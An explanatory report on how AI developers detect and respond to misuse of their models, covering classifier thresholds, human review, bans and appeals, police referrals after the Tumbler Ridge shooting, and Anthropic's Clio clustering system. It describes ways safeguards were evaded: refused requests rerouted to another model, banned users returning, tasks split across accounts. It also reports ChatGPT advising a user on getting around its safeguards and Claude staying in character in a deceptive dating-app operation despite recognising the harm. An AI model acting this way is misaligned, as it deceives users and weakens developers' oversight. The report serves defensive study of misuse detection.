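# How AI developers learn about real-world misuse of their models

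## Why developers need evidence of actual misuse

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic banned two researchers who had used its Claude models to catalogue venoms and redesign toxins in state-supported programmes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its filter for dangerous biology had blocked little of this work because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons.

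Foundation models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. The same model can translate a letter, debug a program and draft a grant application for almost anyone who can open an account. A few of those people will misuse it, either to cause harm or in ways that break the developer's usage policy. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. They design many of these before release, when they have to imagine how attackers will behave, and actual attackers may behave differently.

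Anthropic aimed its biology safeguards mostly at novices because evaluations had found its 2025 models well below the level needed to help an expert with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its newer models, which are better at science. The two researchers were working scientists with novel compounds, painkillers among them, and a plausible medical purpose. Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm, and it banned them for evading its regional restrictions. More testing would not have revealed them, because an evaluation can establish what a model is capable of but, as Anthropic points out, cannot show that anyone would use the capability to develop a weapon.

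Developers can also be wrong about where harm will be visible. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people, on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing inside an exchange revealed the deception or the charges that users paid to keep talking. A safeguard that judges one conversation at a time therefore had very little evidence of misuse. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character.

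### Safeguards and the decisions behind them

Developers use several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. The innermost layer is the model's own training. Human raters score the model's answers, and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. These refusals are useful but unreliable. According to the report, attackers given ten tries could get a hostile instruction past models released up to July 2025 about half the time.

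Developers use classifiers, which are separate models that score a prompt, a response or a whole account for signs of prohibited activity. If the score is above a threshold the developer has set, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a reviewer. Staff also ban account holders, but banned people can come back. In May 2026 Anthropic shut out a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator returned within days.

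Developers restrict who can use their models by refusing whole regions, keeping some of their most capable models from the general public, or asking for evidence of a legitimate job. Anthropic asks for such evidence in computer security. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme that lets defenders continue work that would look suspicious from an unverified user.

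Most of these safeguards exist only while the developer runs the model. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run a copy without classifiers, bans or entry checks unless they choose to add them. Safeguards trained into the model remain, but further training can remove them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make a model resist harmful modification. The developer also has no logs of how these copies are used, so it loses much of its evidence of misuse. Even for models that companies host themselves, the same review finds important gaps in knowledge about how well safeguards work in real use, partly because models change too fast for researchers to test them under realistic conditions.

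Misuse intelligence is evidence of actual or attempted misuse that can inform safeguards. It first helps developers decide what to prohibit, which is hard when the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology queries that could serve either purpose, and such restrictions also affect legitimate scientists.

Evidence of actual misuse also helps developers decide what to detect, and it can contradict analysts' usual assumptions. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The riskiest accounts stood out by asking for hands-on help inside networks that the attacker had already entered, and Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to look for such requests. Technical skill, number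 of techniques and choice of tools, which analysts usually use to judge an attacker, were poor guides to risk. Skill and number of techniques each correlated with risk at less than 0.3, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Whether people used the chat window, the programming interface or the coding agent made no statistical difference. These findings are limited because the score is Anthropic's own estimate, Claude graded part of it, and nobody measured the damage that each account did.

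Developers also need evidence of misuse to set a classifier's threshold, which trades false positives (harmless cases it flags) against false negatives (harmful cases it misses). How hard that trade is depends on what abusers actually ask for, which is often mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a gray zone of translating texts, modifying code and creating websites, where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work. The influence operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT polish their work reports and format data for worksheets. A classifier strict enough to block those requests would also block a lot of ordinary office work.

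When a developer can't tell from a request whether the user means harm, it has to decide which users to give access to. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that vetted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, since nobody can reliably infer intent from highly technical requests.

### Where the evidence comes from

Trust and safety teams, who write the usage policies and act against accounts, review the activity that automated systems and people flag. Analysts search large numbers of conversations for patterns that don't show up in any single one. Threat intelligence investigators start from a suspicious account and try to find out who is behind it, what they want and how they work. Red teamers attack the system with the developer's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Victims, police, journalists and academic researchers report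 what has happened to people outside the platform. Other companies and governments pass on leads from their own systems. Developers also use laboratory evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do or will do when asked, to forecast misuse, and they compare the forecast with the evidence from these other sources. They can refine the forecast by replaying past conversations with a new model.

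In practice, developers combine different sources of evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as possible starting points for an investigation.

Public reporting of such work is recent. Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint disclosure on 14 February 2024, about five threat actors (people or groups that carry out malicious activity), two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the leads came from outside the chat service. Its investigators, who were tracking more than 300 such groups, collected data on activity from infrastructure they knew the groups used and shared it with OpenAI, which identified and closed the accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated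 threat actors* (2024), the groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, looked for coding errors and run basic coding tasks.

OpenAI noted that this was consistent with its earlier red teaming with outside security experts, who had found that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what existing tools could do. The match between forecast and observed misuse is some evidence that the forecast was right, but the sample was unusual. Microsoft had started from groups it already knew, so it could learn little about newcomers this way.

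OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* followed in May 2024 and reported that the operations had not significantly increased their audience by using the company's services. Such reports then became routine. By October 2026, when it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI had been issuing them for two and a half years. Anthropic published its own in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google published a tracker in 2026 on rivals who copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

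Misuse reports have come to cover more subjects. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, and the company believes no other company has publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations, messages or accounts that involve a given kind of misuse.

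### Attempt, assistance and harm

A report of misuse may mean that someone asked a model for harmful help, that the model gave it, or that people outside the conversation were harmed as a result. Cases where only some of these happened are more common than one might expect.

An attempt at misuse can fail completely, but a user refused by one model can also turn to another. Salmon Typhoon, one of the two groups with ties to China in the 2024 disclosure, asked for help with code that might have served a malicious purpose, and Microsoft observed the model decline. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and traced the requests to the platform for virologists, whose developers had set it up to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.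 Anthropic's logs recorded the blocked attempt, but any help from the competitor's model would have been recorded in that company's logs.

The amount of help a model gives varies widely. It is usually measured as uplift, the extra harm, speed or scale that an actor achieves with AI compared with other available tools. Anthropic describes a researcher on avian influenza who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judges that the help was largely clerical. In about an hour, the far stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for another user, including the hypothesis and experimental design, on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity. Ranking the two cases by message count would put them in the wrong order. The conversations don't establish that anyone came to harm in either case.

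Investigators have to look outside the model to assess harm. OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. It based these ratings mostly on what happened outside ChatGPT. For instance, the Russian group had released a fake audio clip about water cuts in La Paz, and the Bolivian government had issued a denial. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though the articles often drew little reaction from readers.

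Even when an operation has a clear effect, it may not be clear how much of that effect the AI produced. The Russian group ran a supposed think tank whose Latin American staff appear not to have known whom they worked for. OpenAI believes those employees wrote most of the think tank's original content. The campaign's score of 5 is for the whole operation, including the employees' work.

The risk score in Guru and colleagues is the sum of three separately scored parts. The actor's intent, skill and evasiveness count for up to 35 points, the model's capacity to enable the harm and the interface used count for up to 35, and impact counts for up to 30. The impact points cover potential as well as actual consequences, so an account can score highly without a known victim.

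Sources of evidence differ in whether they show the attempt, the model's assistance or the resulting harm. Classifiers and reviewers detect attempts. Anyone who can read the full conversation can judge the assistance. Victims, police and journalists see the harm, but often can't tell which model contributed to it, or whether any did. Red teamers make the attempts themselves and can measure how much help they get, but their tests have no victims, so they can't measure actual harm.

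### Coverage, timeliness and reliability

Three measures make such different sources comparable. The first, coverage, is the share of misuse that could in principle appear in a source, whether or not anyone notices it. A developer's logs cover use of the models it hosts, except under zero-data-retention agreements, where the developer doesn't store the content of conversations. They don't cover use of private copies of open-weight models. They may also record only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second provider's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and an image model for the avatars. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise finds that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work, alongside websites and social media accounts.

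Timeliness is the delay between the start of the abuse and a finding that someone can use. The delay depends on who that someone is. Anthropic could act on the 832 accounts when it caught them, while readers of the study waited until June 2026 to learn about cases dating back as far as March 2025. Findings can also become outdated. Within weeks of the bans, the developers of the virologists' platform were working from new subscriptions under new identities, so a list of the old accounts would have been of little use by then.

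Some parts of a finding are more reliable than others. A developer can be almost certain that an account sent particular prompts, because it holds the record. It has to infer who was typing. OpenAI, for example, attributed the Latin American campaign to Russian actors but did not name a government agency. Intent is even harder to establish in the gray zone, where a translation request looks the same whether it comes from a propagandist or a student. Claims about trends are less reliable still, because they depend on how hard the developer was looking. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study year to 56.1% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise.

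## Trust and safety operations: flags, reviews and bans

No trust and safety team can read every conversation on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so software flags a small share and staff read some of it. Their decisions are the developer's most routine evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process for suspected violence.

### One conversation, from score to appeal

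Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings writing about a shooting at the warehouse where he works. He might be drafting a thriller, venting about his manager or planning an attack. A classifier scores each exchange, say 0.93 out of 1, on how closely it resembles prohibited content. OpenAI uses classifiers together with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. People can also flag content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with reports from users.

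The next step depends on the thresholds. A developer might have the system block a reply when the score is above 0.99 and send anything between 0.9 and 0.99 to a queue for human review. With those settings, the warehouse conversation goes to the queue.

A reviewer at OpenAI reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. For example, a chapter outline from the week before makes it more likely that the user is writing a thriller, while questions about when a manager works alone make it less likely. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy, or pass the case to colleagues for a deeper investigation, in which they assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI investigates only a limited subset of cases this way.

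If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic also uses warnings and suspensions. The user can appeal, and staff then reconsider the decision.

Developers can also use reviewers' verdicts as labels for training the next classifier. OpenAI says that it improves its detection methods in response to observed usage, though it doesn't explain how. Reviewers mostly label what the old classifier flagged, so if it gave some kind of misuse a score of 0.1, no reviewer saw it, and the new classifier will probably miss it too. Successful appeals correct mistakes against harmless users, but users who wrongly escaped a ban have no reason to appeal. To find the misuse it missed, a developer needs tips from outside or has to check some conversations that nothing flagged.

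All of this requires a stored conversation. Retention periods vary by company and product, and companies revise them. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer privacy terms let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. By default, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for customers of its programming interface for up to 30 days. Zero-data-retention agreements effectively exempted some business customers from most human review, although a classifier could still block an exchange as it happened. These exemptions exist for good reasons, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets.

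### Why most flags are wrong

The warehouse employee is probably harmless, mainly because serious misuse is so rare that even an excellent classifier flags mostly innocent people.

If 1 in 100,000 conversations is misuse, 10 million conversations will include 100 harmful ones and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will flag 99 of the harmful ones and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. About 1% of the roughly 10,100 flags that reviewers receive will be correct.

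The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the prevalence of misuse, *s* the share of misuse that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the ratio of *p* to *f*. In the example, *f* is 100 times *p*, so there are about 100 false flags for each true one. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would find one more harmful conversation and leave the share almost unchanged. Reducing *f* helps much more. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until the classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless conversations, and this lowers the catch rate to 80%. Reviewers now get 80 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 7% of flags are correct, but the classifier misses 20 harmful conversations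 instead of one.

A second stage of review lets the developer keep the low threshold and still get a usable list. For example, reviewers might uphold 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Upheld by reviewers | 89 | about 100 | about 47% |

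The improvement is large because reviewers start from a pool in which misuse is already about 1,000 times more common than on the whole platform. It also depends on reviewers' mistakes being largely independent of the classifier's, which may not be the case. If the classifier flags a thriller because it contains a realistic attack plan, a reviewer who reads only the same page may well make the same mistake. Most of the second stage's value comes from reading the rest of the conversation and the account's history, which gives the reviewer evidence that the classifier didn't use.

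Review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes a flag, 10,100 flags take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. A developer can use a slower, more accurate model to screen the classifier's flags before staff see them. This shortens the queue, but the second model can also miss real misuse.

How accurate a flag has to be depends on what the developer does with it. Automatically blocking every flagged exchange would interrupt one harmless conversation in 1,000, which many users would tolerate. If the developer banned every flagged account on the same evidence, about 99 in 100 bans would be mistakes. Even after the human review in the table, if the developer called the police about every upheld case, more than half of those calls would be mistakes.

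### Flags, bans and prevalence

The number of flags is a poor measure of how much misuse there is. In the example, there are about a hundred times as many flags (10,100) as harmful conversations (100). The number of flags can also double overnight with no change in users' behaviour, if an update to the classifier raises its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Bans are a better guide to misuse than flags, because someone has usually applied a stricter test before banning an account. But the number of bans can exceed the number of people banned, since one fraudster may lose 500 accounts. A rise in bans may also only reflect better detection, as may the rise in riskier accounts that Guru and colleagues found.

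Random sampling lets a developer estimate how common misuse is without relying on what its classifier flags. Reviewers label every conversation in the sample, and the share they label as misuse is an estimate of prevalence. If a kind of misuse occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

The method works poorly for the rarest and most dangerous misuse. If 1 in 100,000 conversations involves such misuse, the same sample would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers' mistakes matter even more. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as misuse, they will report about 100 false cases along with the real one, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

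A developer can use reviewers' time more efficiently by sampling some conversations at a higher rate than others. Reviewers might read every flagged conversation and one in 1,000 of the rest, counting each case of misuse they find among the rest as 1,000. The estimated total is correct on average if the developer knows each conversation's chance of selection, and the unflagged sample gives a direct estimate of how much misuse the classifier misses. When misuse is very rare, though, a single case in that sample can change the total by 1,000. Sampling also requires staff to read the conversations of people nobody suspects of misuse, which is one reason developers have turned to software that groups conversations by theme.

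### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months, so the number rose almost eightfold. Misuse of Claude may have grown, but it seems unlikely to have grown that fast. The published total can't confirm this, because it covers breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions as well as harmful behaviour, and Anthropic does not break it down by reason. A campaign against resellers or automated sign-ups could account for most of the increase.

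The figures on appeals are more informative. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. That is about 3 appeals per 100 bans, and the ratio was still only about 3.5 per 100 in the first half of 2026. By then the success rate of appeals had risen from about 4% to almost 11%. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously, or started banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove.

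The appeals also don't show how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is the total if it made no other mistakes. If users who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That figure is probably too high, because wrongly banned users tend to have more reason to appeal. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, while a student who loses access the night before a deadline has a very good one. But some innocent users will have given up or opened a new account instead of appealing.

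OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of reports the company sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but gives no total for bans or appeals. NCMEC is the US clearinghouse that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material and passes them to police. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, concerning 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period.

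ChatGPT and Claude differ in how many users they have and what those users upload, so the difference in reports doesn't mean that ChatGPT attracts eight times as many offenders. OpenAI also explained in its child-safety report for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of people reported.

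Hash-matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, or 84%. It is very reliable, because a match means that the file is already on a list of known abuse material, but it can't recognise anything new. A classifier for unknown material led to 2,018 reports, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other dangers to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. It says these detection tools cover its first-party services, so the figures may reveal little about people who use Claude through another company's product.

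According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. More users, more image uploads and better detection would each raise the number even if abuse had not increased. Ars Technica also found that Google publishes statistics on its NCMEC reports without saying what share relate to AI, so its total doesn't isolate abuse involving Gemini and can't easily be compared with OpenAI's.

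### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports these facts and OpenAI's confirmation that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

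Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and that a human review led to the ban. The reviewers also had to decide whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI's standard for doing so at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the account didn't meet it.

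OpenAI employees apparently disagreed about that decision. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) says that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times in June 2025 and that employees debated whether to refer the case. A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to contact Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

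The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that Van Rootselaar had used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after her name became public. A developer can therefore lose some of its evidence by banning a user, because if the user returns under a new identity, a reviewer who opens the new account has no way of knowing about the flags on the old one.

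O'Leary also described looser criteria for telling police. Under the new protocol, OpenAI can treat the risk of violence as imminent even if a user hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

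O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", so the work had at least begun before the shooting. Looser criteria for new flags didn't help with an account that the company had already reviewed and closed. Solomon evidently saw this gap. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March he asked OpenAI to reconsider, for every message it had flagged in the past year, whether the RCMP should see it. Such a review is possible only if the developer has kept the messages.

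OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting police. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that OpenAI published no earlier figure and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many concerned threats to specific people. By comparison, OpenAI reported that governments asked it for the content of users' conversations 146 times in the first half of the year.

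OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty, and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI gives its own reviewers.

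Within weeks of the shooting, legal scholar Michael Geist argued against a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that in hindsight a police report would have been better than a ban alone, but he objects to requiring companies to monitor what users say and report it on weaker grounds. People who had done nothing wrong could face police investigations "or worse", and companies would have a reason to watch everyone more closely. He also sees no natural limit to such a rule, because emails, text messages and cloud documents pass through technology companies too, and few people would want their email provider to read their drafts for signs of violence.

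OpenAI has made a narrower version of the argument. It told reporters that it avoids over-enforcement because a police visit can distress the person concerned, according to Seek Your Sounds. The number of people reported could also be large. The White Hatter, a Canadian online-safety organisation, cites OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency. Most of them are presumably no danger to anyone else, but a company that feared being sued for not reporting users might report many of them. Some would then stop confiding in chatbots, and would miss the crisis helplines and encouragement to seek care that a chatbot might have offered.

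The base-rate arithmetic supports Geist on raw flags, but it helps OpenAI less in the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time staff discuss whether to call the police, an account has been through a classifier, a human review and a ban, and the proportion of dangerous people among such accounts must be far higher than among users in general. Whether referrals are justified depends on how much higher. If one in 20 of the people OpenAI bans for violent content would go on to attack someone, hardly anyone would object to 19 unnecessary police visits for each attacker. If the proportion were one in 20,000, the objection would be strong. OpenAI's promise that it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how many other accounts meet the new criteria.

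The courts may decide whether companies have to warn police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. The case centres on a duty to warn police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

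OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is a fairly strong defence of the model's training, although the magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards. The refusals reflect less well on OpenAI's monitoring. They are easy to count, and hundreds of them to one user are a warning sign. If many of them came after June 2025, OpenAI had a chance to notice that she had returned.

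Geist would instead require companies to disclose their criteria for contacting police and publish how often they do so each year. If the criteria prove too strict, he would have the government write uniform ones. Bill C-34, which is before Canada's Parliament, includes part of this proposal. According to a critical Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, chatbot companies would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria, if any, they use for alerting the RCMP to a risk of death or serious injury. The bill would also require them to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to an "appropriate" crisis service, without defining "appropriate" or specifying whether the police qualify.

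## Finding abuse patterns across many conversations

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords. Each request could have been ordinary marketing work and none broke the usage policy, so a reviewer who read a single conversation would have had good reason to dismiss it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the pattern across accounts revealed a spam operation, and that the company removed the whole network.

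Companies that copy a model by training on its answers can hide in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily generate. One reseller's network also mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests, according to The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities*. Anthropic says repetition reveals such a campaign, because hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of versions of one prompt.

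Abusers can also divide a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send each part from a different account. The harm then appears only when the transcripts are taken together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalizes this and points out that a monitor can cover only the agents its operator controls, so it misses any part sent to another company's model.

### How Clio groups conversations

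Anthropic found the spam network with Clio, a system in which Claude reads conversations so that staff don't have to. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes the method, and later systems build on it or resemble it. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

Clio first has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. For one of the spam accounts, the answer might be "suggest search keywords for garden furniture". Clio computes other attributes directly, such as the number of turns.

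An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so "list search terms for patio chairs" would be close to the garden furniture request even though the two share few words. Several of the networks Clio found used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It looks for *k* centres that make this sum as small as possible:

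Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖²

Here *e*ᵢ is the vector for conversation *i* and *c*ⱼ is the centre of group *j*, so the formula adds up each conversation's squared distance from its nearest centre. The algorithm assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group's vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description for it. A large run produces thousands of groups, so Clio also combines them into a few dozen broad categories that give analysts a place to start. Analysts can browse these as a list or on a map coloured by, for example, the share of requests that Claude refused. The spam network appeared on the map as an island, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*.

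Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each would need more than 8,000 hours. To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than these.

### Using Clio for enforcement

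When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that contain private information. OpenAI's researchers had a similar rule when they studied how people use ChatGPT. According to United Nations University, they used a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off both of these filters, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. They then review the conversations much as they would flagged ones. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a group. It excludes trusted organisations with zero-data-retention agreements from the analysis.

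Besides the spam accounts, Clio found people reselling access to Claude, and many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit roleplay. Anthropic generally doesn't ban users for a single explicit conversation. It removed the roleplay accounts because they were coordinated, which nobody could have told from one transcript.

Anthropic also used Clio when its staff didn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and it used Clio to group a large sample of the conversations in which the model did so. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped staff refine safeguards and act against accounts, but give no examples. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about politics and voting, then grouped them with Clio. Many were harmless, such as explanations of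 how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was routine campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibits.

### Finding the classifiers' mistakes

Clio can expose some of the misuse that classifiers miss, since it can work from a random sample that includes conversations nothing flagged.

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each conversation in such a sample from 1 to 5 for concern. For every group, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement on individual conversations could well be lower, because averaging hides many disagreements.

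The groups where the two measures diverged were useful for finding the classifiers' errors. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about "unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", and 60% in one about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the policy bans tracking people. They also wrongly flagged combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* characters and ordinary programming questions about security.

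Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as the ground truth for judging the classifiers, and found it highly reliable in their own tests. But if Claude and the classifiers overlook the same kind of abuse, both measures will be low and the group will look fine. The 31% figure also doesn't mean that the classifiers missed the other 69%, because some of that roleplay may have been within the rules and Claude may have refused some of the rest.

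An error that affects a whole topic is easier to fix than scattered individual errors. Anthropic's staff, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explain that when they find harmless topics that Claude refuses too often, they hire people to write new training examples on those topics and generate others artificially. They don't train on users' conversations for this purpose.

### What grouping misses

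Clio is poorly suited to finding the rarest and most dangerous misuse. Suppose one user in a sample of 100,000 conversations asks for help making a nerve agent. If groups average 50 conversations, k-means might put the request with 49 questions about pesticides, and Claude would probably name the group after pesticides. Switching off the minimum group size wouldn't help, because a single request doesn't form its own group. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't reliably find a single extreme case, and that failing to find a kind of abuse doesn't prove it is absent. Clio also has no information about what users do after the chat, such as whether the spammers' pages reached the top of search results.

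The groups are also a poor measure of prevalence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". In tests on topics, which are easier to judge than behaviour, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their group's description. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's groups to understand what each category contains.

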